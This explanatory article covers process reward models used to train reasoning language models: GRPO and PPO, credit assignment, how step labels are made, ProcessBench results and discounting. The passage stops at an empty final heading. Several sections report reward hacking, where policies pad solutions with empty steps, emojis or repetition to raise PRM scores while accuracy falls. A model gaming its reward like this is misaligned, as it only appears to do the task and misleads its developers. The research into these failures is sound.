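# Learned step-by-step rewards for training reasoning models, and when they become unreliable

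## Reinforcement learning on written reasoning and the reward for each step

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematics problem. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several finished solutions and to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Step scores are useful in reinforcement learning because a solution can run to thousands of words, and a single mark for the final answer gives very little information about where the work went wrong. Results have been mixed, however, because a model in training can learn to get high step scores in ways that have nothing to do with solving the problem.

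### How the training works

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats these draws as a series of choices. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing what to write next. A rollout is a complete solution sampled from the policy. A step is a segment of the rollout, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that receives its own score. The prefix is the question together with the steps written so far. The boundaries between steps are set by convention. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions rule-based detectors, strict output formats and special marker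 tokens as the ways to find them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each question. On mathematics problems, it had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare that answer with the known correct one. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek added a second rule-based reward for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags, but did not score the intermediate steps. Each update used 32 questions, and therefore 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 updates. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

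The size of a reward means little on its own, because questions differ in difficulty. The update therefore subtracts a reference value, called a baseline, from each reward. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was introduced in the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the average reward of all the rollouts for the same question as its baseline. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, which GRPO also rescales by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The baseline is 0.25, so the right solutions have a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on how a completion compares with others from the same prompt. If all 16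 solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, even though generating the solutions used compute.

The update changes the policy's parameters to make each token of the rollout more probable given the text before it if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

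An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, called a value function, that predicts future reward from each prefix. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

If rewards arrive at several points in a solution, rather than only at the end, the algorithm needs a rule for which rewards to credit to each step. It usually credits a step with its return, the total reward from that step to the end of the solution. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. The advantage of a step is its return minus a baseline.

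### The credit assignment problem

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes Marvin Minsky's description of the credit assignment problem: "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved". Written reasoning involves many such decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, puts a typical solution at around 500 tokens for grade-school questions and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek found that R1 used 8,793 reasoning tokens on average on problems from 2024 competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. When GRPO uses only a final reward, it gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

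To illustrate the consequence, suppose the policy is given this problem: "Pens cost 3 dollars each. Ana buys four, pays with a 20-dollar note and shares the change equally with her brother. How much does each get?" The right answer is 4 dollars. The policy writes four steps, and a PRM gives each a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

| Step | Text | Status | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
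| 1 | Four pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars. | correct | 0.9 |
| 2 | The change is 20 minus 12. | correct | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20 minus 12 is 6. | contains the error | 0.2 |
| 4 | Half of 6 is 3, so each gets 3 dollars. | builds on the error; final answer wrong | 0.3 |

Under a verifiable reward, this rollout gets 0. If some of the other rollouts for the question reached the right answer, this rollout's advantage is negative, and the update makes all four steps less likely, including the first two, which were fine.

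Over many rollouts the unfairness partly evens out. Step 1 also begins many solutions that end correctly, and those updates raise its probability, so the average update to step 1 reflects how often solutions that begin that way succeed. But this averaging takes many samples, and the longer the solution, the more each token's update depends on successes and failures unrelated to it. Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, attribute unstable and inefficient learning on long tasks to the single final reward. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter solutions. R1-Zero's results suggest it can work for longer ones too, since DeepSeek allowed rollouts of 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, and the model still improved enormously. So the argument for step rewards is mainly that they could make learning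 more efficient, since models can plainly learn from final answers alone.

Checking answers has other limits. A solution can reach the right number through wrong reasoning and still receive the full reward. Many questions also have no reference answer to check against. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to train a model to do the scoring.

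A PRM takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a score for the current step. People can supply the labels it learns from, or software can estimate them. Training usually applies the score as a reward at the last token of the step. For Ana's pens, the scores point to step 3, which checking the final answer alone cannot do. It is less obvious how an algorithm should use the four scores. Step 1 might get credit only for its own 0.9, or the later 0.2 might also count against it. Step 4 halves 6 correctly but still gives a wrong answer. Depending on the rule for combining the scores, training can make the same step more likely or less likely.

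### From step feedback to checked answers

The modern comparison begins with *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), in which Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind treated each step as one action of the policy and trained a PRM on human judgements of where a solution first went wrong. They also used the PRM in expert iteration, a mild form of reinforcement learning. At each step the policy proposed 96 candidates, and the software kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. The policy then learned to imitate the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems and released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels. They deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, and tested the PRM only by its ability to pick correct solutions. They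 explained its success by credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning that another solution is wrong adds little, whereas a step label gives the error's location. This argument concerns training the scorer and does not by itself show that a policy learns better from the scorer's output. Later in 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with automatic ones in *Math-Shepherd* and ran PPO with a reward at the end of each step, an early case of reinforcement learning driven by automatically trained step scores. *DeepSeekMath* tried step rewards with GRPO a few months later.

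In 2025 the field turned to verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning tasks without a neural reward model for either steps or whole solutions, saying that such models are susceptible to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning and that retraining them takes substantial resources. It listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts but added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. Cheng and colleagues name Kimi K1.5, from another Chinese developer, as a second prominent model trained on checked answers. Researchers nevertheless kept working on finer-grained credit assignment. In a survey, Zhang counts 56 such methods between January 2024 and July 2026, some built on PRMs.

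### Selecting with a PRM and training against it

DeepSeek found that PRMs were good at reranking a model's best solutions, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the computation they required. Gao and colleagues report that reward models that do well at selecting solutions may not help training, and may even make it worse than training on checked answers alone. Liu and colleagues, surveying direct comparisons, conclude that PRMs are often better than whole-solution scorers at selection and search in multi-step reasoning, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

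Selection does not change the policy. The policy writes, for example, 100 solutions to one question, and the PRM scores the steps of each. A rule such as taking the lowest step score gives each solution a single score, and the software returns the solution with the highest one. When the PRM overrates a bad solution, the user gets a wrong answer to that question. A larger pool is more likely to contain a solution that the PRM overrates, but the pool is still limited to text that the policy already tends to write. The error also does not affect how the policy answers the next question.

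Reinforcement learning can amplify small errors in the PRM. Suppose the PRM overrates a phrase that appears in one rollout in a thousand. That rollout earns a high advantage, so the update makes the phrase more likely. The next batch contains more instances of it, which also score highly, and within a few hundred updates the phrase may appear in almost every rollout. The policy needs no representation of the PRM or its flaws, because training reinforces whatever scored well. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving at the task it was meant to measure. When Gao and colleagues added PRM scores to the checked-answer reward for a small model, the solutions filled up with short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji.

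The reward model also gets less reliable as training proceeds. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model learns from a finite set of solutions and has to extrapolate as the changing policy's text moves further from that set. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledged the problem early and experimented with retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts. How much this matters probably depends on how strongly training optimizes the policy against the reward model. Uesato and colleagues ran only five rounds of expert iteration, each imitating the best of 96 candidates, which is a much milder test of a reward model than thousands of updates. In their preliminary tests on policies that had first learned from human-written solutions, retraining the reward model between rounds made no significant difference.

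A program that compares a final answer with a known one leaves the policy far less to exploit than a learned scorer does. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a PRM as a learned verifier that reintroduces at the step level the gameability that checked answers had removed at the outcome level. *VeriGate* (2026) also calls it problematic to rely naively on PRM scores as the main reward, because a policy can exploit systematic artefacts in the scorer without reasoning any better.

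## How a process reward model is trained and what its scores mean

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers either train it to write a verdict token at the end of each step or replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a number. They then train it on solutions in which every step has a label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss:

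loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i, rᵢ is the PRM's score for that step, and the sum runs over the steps of the solution. A bad step with a score of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while a good step with the same score adds about 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore moves each score towards the proportion of similar steps that have the label 1, so the meaning of a score depends on where the labels came from.

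### Human markers

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The markers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. They marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and negative otherwise. To qualify, each marker had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of the screening questions.

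For about 95% of the labels, markers stopped at the first negative step. In the example of Ana's pens, a marker would approve steps 1 and 2, reject step 3 ("20 minus 12 is 6") and never reach step 4. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to control the cost and partly to allow a simple comparison with labels for whole solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the more basic reason that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined.

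OpenAI's team mostly showed the markers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM on the new labels between rounds. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as sampling them uniformly.

### Sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* avoids human marking by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. For each step, a language model with 7 billion parameters, called the completer, takes the solution up to and including that step and writes eight continuations to the end. A program then checks the final answers. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

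There are two ways to turn the results into a label. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the fraction that reach it. Suppose the completer gets these results for Ana's pens, where the right answer is 4 dollars:

| Prefix ends with | Is the step right? | Correct continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: four pens cost 12 dollars | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
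| Step 2: the change is 20 minus 12 | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3: 20 minus 12 is 6 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 4: each gets 3 dollars | follows from the error | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two continuations recovered from step 3, perhaps by redoing the subtraction or by making a second mistake that cancelled the first. The hard label therefore marks step 3 as correct even though it is wrong, and places the error one step too late. This need not be rare, because if the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

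A weak completer causes the opposite mistake, where a correct step is labeled wrong. If the completer can solve an olympiad problem only 5% of the time from a correct first step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. Sampling 64 continuations lowers that probability to about 4%, but it raises the chance that the wrong step in the previous paragraph gets a label of 1 to 99.9%.

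*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied the fraction of continuations that must succeed for a step to be labeled correct. As this threshold rose from one eighth to seven eighths, the resulting PRMs got worse. The lenient rule, under which a single success is enough, worked best. This suggests that labeling correct steps as wrong on hard problems did more damage than labeling wrong steps as correct, at least with the completers used in the paper.

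### Judgement by a language model

Developers can also ask a strong language model to read a solution and mark each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, gave this job to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the company's general-purpose models. The judge assesses the step itself, as a human marker does, so a lucky recovery later on does not affect the label. The labels are only as good as the judge's mathematics, though. (Some developers use a judge's verdicts directly as rewards, and others derive step rewards from the ratio of two models' probabilities; both methods do without step labels.)

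### Three meanings of a score

These labels answer different questions. A score can estimate *step correctness*, meaning that this step is right taken on its own. It can estimate *prefix correctness*, meaning that no error has occurred so far. Or it can estimate *answer probability*, the chance that the final answer will be right. Ana's pens separate the three:

| Step | Step correctness | Prefix correctness | Answer probability |
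|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 (half of 6 is 3) | 0 | 0 |

Step correctness (whether a step is right) and prefix correctness (whether every step so far is right) are the same up to and including the first error. Human labeling usually stops there, so PRM800K has almost no data that would train a PRM to estimate one rather than the other. A model being trained with the PRM keeps writing after its mistakes, and the PRM has to extrapolate to score those later steps.

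The distinction matters when the scores are used as rewards. Each step-correctness score applies only to its own step, so an algorithm can reasonably use it as that step's reward, although this also rewards true statements that don't advance the solution. Prefix correctness can never rise from one step to the next, so an algorithm that adds up these scores penalizes the policy for the same mistake again at every later step, even though the useful information is the drop from 1 to 0 at step 3.

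Answer probability is already a forecast of everything that comes later, so an algorithm that adds up these forecasts as rewards counts the same future several times. The change in the forecast is a better measure of a step's contribution, and it is +0.125 for step 2 and −0.75 for step 3. The level of the forecast also depends on the difficulty of the question and the strength of the completer, and the step deserves credit for neither. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of predictor a value model, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that training a PRM on sampled continuations in effect turns it into one.

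They found support for this when they used PRMs to select solutions. If each score is a separate probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest, and this worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. If the scores are forecasts, the last one already takes the whole solution into account. For PRMs trained on continuations, using only the last score worked significantly better than multiplying the scores or taking the lowest.

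### ProcessBench and the quality of the labels

The main evidence on label quality comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a PRM must identify the first wrong step in a written solution or judge that there are no wrong steps. Its problems range from grade-school questions (GSM8K) through school competitions (MATH) to olympiads (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. A PRM that approves every step scores 0 because its accuracy on solutions with errors is 0.

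Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on four sets of labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and also had it choose the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven other test sets.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
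| Continuations (Alibaba) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human markers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge's labels and those from Alibaba's continuations are the easiest to compare, because only the labels differ. The judge's labels produced a clearly better error detector. PRM800K did best with the fewest samples, including on olympiad problems, even though its own problems all come from MATH. But its solutions came from a different model, and its markers were doing nearly the same task as the one in ProcessBench, so its lead is not due only to label accuracy.

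On the easy problems of GSM8K, however, Alibaba's continuation labels gave a higher F1 than human labels (74.0 against 68.2). This fits the arithmetic above, since a completer that nearly always solves the problem rarely marks a correct step as wrong.

The ranking by best-of-8 accuracy is quite different, with Alibaba's continuations first. This ranking is weak evidence, since the four results lie within 1.6 percentage points and simply taking the most common answer among the eight did better than any of them, at 66.2%. A plausible reason for the disagreement between the two tests is that models often reach a right answer through a wrong step, more often on harder problems. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so it favours a PRM that gives such solutions high scores. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues looked only at ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained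 on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Several public PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly grading the answer.

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations put the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels worked substantially better than soft ones after this filtering, though there had been little difference before. The PRMs that Alibaba released from this work reached an average F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

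ProcessBench leaves much of what matters in reinforcement learning untested. It does not test steps after the first error, and it does not count a true but pointless step as a mistake. It also needs only a cut-off between good and bad steps, while training uses the size of every score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a second benchmark, PRMBench, that covers some of what ProcessBench misses. PRMBench labels each step with a type of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Language models introduced the errors and people checked them. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM did worst on simplicity, which includes redundant steps, scoring 52.1 compared with 71.0 for soundness. A policy that learned to pad its solutions would exploit this weakness.

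Both benchmarks also use a fixed collection of solutions, whereas a policy in training changes what it writes in response to the scores. Even a change in the type of model can make a PRM less useful. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues used PRMs to guide seven language models as they wrote. The PRMs improved the results of conventional mathematics models, but did not help models trained for long reasoning and sometimes made their results worse.

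### The shortage of wrong steps

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. This is possible because a solution that first goes wrong at its seventh step supplies six correct steps and one wrong one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that this imbalance, combined with a loss that treats each step separately, teaches PRMs to overrate wrong steps that look plausible.

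Studies have shown that PRMs often overrate bad steps. *PRMBench* (2025) found two public PRMs that correctly judged over 95% of good steps but, on average, only 17% of bad ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM correctly judged 95.4% of good steps and 30.7% of bad ones. Not all PRMs have this bias. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, correctly judged 74% of bad steps but only 52% of good ones.

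It is less clear that imbalance is the cause. Alibaba's PRM learned from filtered continuations, so the figures for PRM800K do not describe its training data. Agrawal and colleagues also trained it further on balanced data, in which each good step was paired with a bad one. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the false positive rate (the share of bad steps that pass as good) fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. With a different loss on the same pairs, it fell to 61.8%.

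The new loss is part of their method, PRISM. It compares a good step and a bad step that follow the same prefix:

loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the good and bad steps, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on this difference, and it shrinks as the good step's score rises relative to the bad step's. To get more pairs, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a bad next step. For example, after "Four pens cost 12 dollars", the step "each gets 4 dollars" would count as bad because it comes too early, even though it is true. This raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. PRISM also orders the pairs from easy to hard.

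The full PRISM method cut false positives on PRMBench to 47.1%, but the share of good steps the PRM rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. It brought no overall gain on ProcessBench, where F1 rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 1.9 on OlympiadBench. PRISM seems partly to have made the PRM stricter, which is still useful if false positives do more harm than false negatives.

Agrawal and colleagues claim that they do, and prove it for selecting the best of N solutions with a scorer that can only pass or fail each one. Let p be the proportion of solutions that are correct and α the proportion of wrong solutions that the scorer passes. If it never fails a correct solution, the accuracy of selection approaches

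p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows. With p = 0.25 and α = 0.2, that is 62.5%, and further samples cannot raise it. Now suppose instead that the scorer passes no wrong solutions but fails half of the correct ones. Selection is then right about 90% of the time with 16 samples and approaches 100% with more, because one recognised solution is enough.

The proof does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of a step by a factor that grows exponentially with the step's score. This can make an overrated step far too common, but it also makes an underrated step far too rare, and an algorithm with a baseline will discourage correct steps that score below the baseline. The claim is still plausible, because a policy can repeat a single overrated trick on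 every question, while an underrated step does lasting harm only if no other correct route scores well.

The direct evidence comes from one small experiment, in which Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, once using Alibaba's PRM and once using the PRISM version. Accuracy was higher with PRISM on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and on the AMC, an American school competition (9.6% against 3.6%). It was slightly higher on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and slightly lower on two other sets. Neither policy solved any AIME problems. PRISM changed the ranking of steps as well as the balance of errors, so the gain on GSM8K cannot be attributed to the change in false positives alone.

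### Tying step scores to the outcome

A different response to noisy labels is to build the relation between steps and answers into the PRM. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, do this with Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). Their PRM outputs h(t), the probability that step t makes the first error given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that no error has occurred by step t is then a product:

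S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

CRM treats S at the last step as the probability that the answer is correct, and gives each step a reward of log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability. If the four values of h for Ana's pens are 0.02, 0.03, 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards are about −0.02, −0.03, −2.30 and −0.11, and the probability of a correct answer is about 9%. Step 3 receives nearly all of the penalty, and step 4 receives little even though it carries the mistake forward.

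The training loss has three parts. The first raises the final S for correct solutions, the second lowers it for wrong ones, and the third raises the probability that a wrong solution's first error occurred at the labelled step. CRM thus treats the probability that the steps so far are correct as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is valid only if an error always leads to a wrong answer. The labels came from *Math-Shepherd*, so a lucky recovery from an error still causes the wrong step to be labelled as the first error.

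CRM nevertheless worked much better in reinforcement learning than a standard PRM trained on the same labels. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter policy and using no checked answers, CRM reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the standard PRM and 76.2% for training on checked answers alone. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 43.3%, 10.0% and 30.0%, respectively. That exam has only 30 questions, and adding checked answers to CRM lowered its score to 33.3%, so differences of this size are weak evidence about how CRM compares with checked answers. With the standard PRM, rewards kept rising while the policy filled its solutions with repetition and its accuracy fell. This did not happen in the CRM run.

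CRM still depends on information about where errors occur. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses error locations, accuracy in choosing the best of 128 solutions dropped from 56.6% to 38.2%. Restoring the locations for a tenth of the data raised it to 47.6%.

Jia and colleagues try to learn where errors occur from final answers alone. Their method, learnable credit assignment (LCA), gives every prefix of a solution a probability pₜ that it contains an error. Training failed when they used the highest pₜ as the estimate for the whole solution, which is the obvious choice because a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes is. The last prefix contains the entire solution and is enough to predict the outcome, so the PRM learned to score that prefix and gave meaningless values to the rest.

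LCA instead uses a weighted average, weighting each prefix in proportion to exp(pₜ/α), where α is now a temperature setting. With α = 1, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 give the solution an error probability of 0.62, compared with 0.90 using the highest value and 0.50 using the plain average. Prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more, but every prefix contributes to the loss and therefore to training. Jia and colleagues prove that under a mild assumption, and with a small enough α, the loss is lowest when every prefix has its true label.

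A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained with LCA on *Math-Shepherd* solutions, without their noisy step labels, reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same model trained with those labels. The best competing method averaged 38.1 but beat LCA on both sets of olympiad problems. Jia and colleagues chose α by its results on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which somewhat favours LCA there.

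Jia and colleagues acknowledge that LCA trails PRMs trained on human step labels. Some of the gap may come from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. In a separate test, they removed that source of noise by deriving the label of each whole solution in PRM800K from its human step labels. LCA then nearly matched a PRM that had access to every step label. They have not yet used LCA to train a policy, but they point out that it needs no sampled continuations, so retraining it as the policy changes would take little compute.

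## From step scores to discounted credit for each token

A PRM scores steps, but the policy chooses tokens, so training needs a rule that turns a handful of scores into an advantage for every token. The usual rule places each score on the last token of its step and gives every other token a reward of 0. It then computes a return for each step:

Gₜ = Σ γ^(i−t) rᵢ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is again the PRM's score for step i, and the sum runs from step t to the last step. This is sum-form credit. (Min-form credit, a more recent alternative, uses the lowest of these scores in place of their sum.) For Ana's pens the returns are:

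| Step | PRM score | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.00 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| 3 (error) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 (builds on the error) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Returns are easiest to compute backwards. With γ = 0.9, step 4 has a return of 0.3, step 3 has 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, and step 2 has 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 1.22.

### From the return to the gradient

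Subtracting a baseline b from the return gives the advantage, Aₜ = Gₜ − b, which every token in the step shares if there is no discounting within steps. The update then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

Σ A × ∇ log π(token | text before it)

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the rollout and π is the probability that the policy gave to each one. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the token's log-probability fastest. The advantage sets how far the parameters move, and a negative one reverses the direction.

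Tokens with the same advantage can get updates of different sizes, depending on their probabilities. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. Multiplied by the advantage, this gives a gradient of 0.01 times the advantage for a token that had a 99% chance of being written, and 0.9 times the advantage for one that had a 10% chance. In "20 minus 12 is 6", the policy probably gave "is" a probability close to 1, so a negative advantage for the step mostly affects the "6".

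The baseline determines which steps the update encourages. With γ = 1 and a baseline of 1.0, the four steps in the Ana's pens example have advantages of 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.7. The first two become more likely and the last two less likely, which is roughly what we want. But step 4 gets a larger penalty than step 3, which made the mistake, because step 4's return includes no later scores. When all the scores are positive, returns tend to shrink towards the end of a solution, so using the same baseline for every position puts late steps at a disadvantage.

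### What discounting does

If γ is 0, each step gets credit only for its own score, and if γ is 1, every later score counts as much as its own. Values in between give scores less weight the further ahead they are. With γ = 0.9, a score ten steps ahead keeps about 35% of its weight. Discounting removes some noise from the credit for early steps, since much of what happens later has little to do with them. But it also reduces the credit or blame a step gets for effects that appear much later. If the policy sets up the wrong equation in step 1 and the PRM gives a low score only at step 20, about 14% of that score counts toward step 1.

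Many implementations treat each token as a separate action, and then the discount applies once per token. A factor of 0.99 looks mild, but over a step of 100 tokens it leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Suppose each step of Ana's solution were 100 tokens long. The last token of step 1 would have a return of

0.9 + 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 1.23

and the first token of the same step would have a return of only 0.46, because even the step's own score lies 99 tokens ahead of it. The discount between steps would also depend on how wordy they were. Matching a step discount of 0.9 with 100-token steps takes a token discount of about 0.999. Even that is severe for a final reward in a solution of 10,000 tokens, where the first token would see about 0.005% of it.

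This is one reason to avoid discounting, as most developers do. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. Because a written solution always ends, it doesn't need γ below 1 to keep returns finite, as a never-ending task would.

Some researchers discount on purpose to get shorter solutions. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, a discount makes the same answer worth less the later it comes. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the shortest solutions among the most accurate policies. How close γ must be depends on the problem. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens and another is always right in 2,000.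 With γ = 0.9999, their discounted rewards are about 0.814 and 0.819, so the more accurate policy scores slightly higher. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.33 and 0.14, and training would favour the less accurate policy. In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the correctness reward, and only over reasoning tokens. They cut the average length substantially on GSM8K and MATH without losing accuracy.

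Different rewards can also have different discounts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of PPO that gives each type of reward its own γ. A low γ worked better for the repetition penalty because it kept the penalty near the repeated tokens. The correctness reward worked better with a high γ, and when it was too low, the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer immediately. By the same reasoning, a PRM score based only on the quality of that step could have a lower γ than the reward for the final answer, although that experiment did not use a PRM.

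### PPO with a value network

PPO deals with the shrinking returns by using its value function, V, as the baseline. It usually combines the value function's predictions with the observed rewards through generalised advantage estimation (GAE). First it computes how much better or worse each step turned out than predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(prefix after step t) − V(prefix before step t)

The advantage is then

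Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far later surprises count towards earlier steps. PPO normally does this token by token, but whole steps are easier to follow. Suppose γ = 1 and the value function predicts the returns in the second column below before each step of Ana's pens.

| Step | Predicted return | A, λ = 0 | A, λ = 0.5 | A, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
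| 2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the predictions for later prefixes cancel out, and each advantage is the return minus the prediction. The worse-than-predicted result at step 3 therefore fully lowers the advantages of steps 1 and 2. With λ = 0, only step 3 gets a negative advantage, and step 4 correctly gets zero because the value function had already predicted a poor ending.

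This only works if the value function is accurate. If it had predicted 1.1 instead of 0.9 before step 3, then with λ = 0 step 2's advantage would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 and step 3's would fall to −0.6, even though the solution was the same. With a larger λ, the advantages depend less on the predictions but contain more noise from the rest of the rollout. Yang and colleagues find that most methods for language models rely on full observed returns and make little use of learned value predictions.

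PPO also commonly reduces the reward at each token by a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty then becomes part of the return, so drift in step 4 lowers the credit of step 1. GRPO adds this penalty directly to the loss instead of including it in the advantages.

### GRPO with step scores

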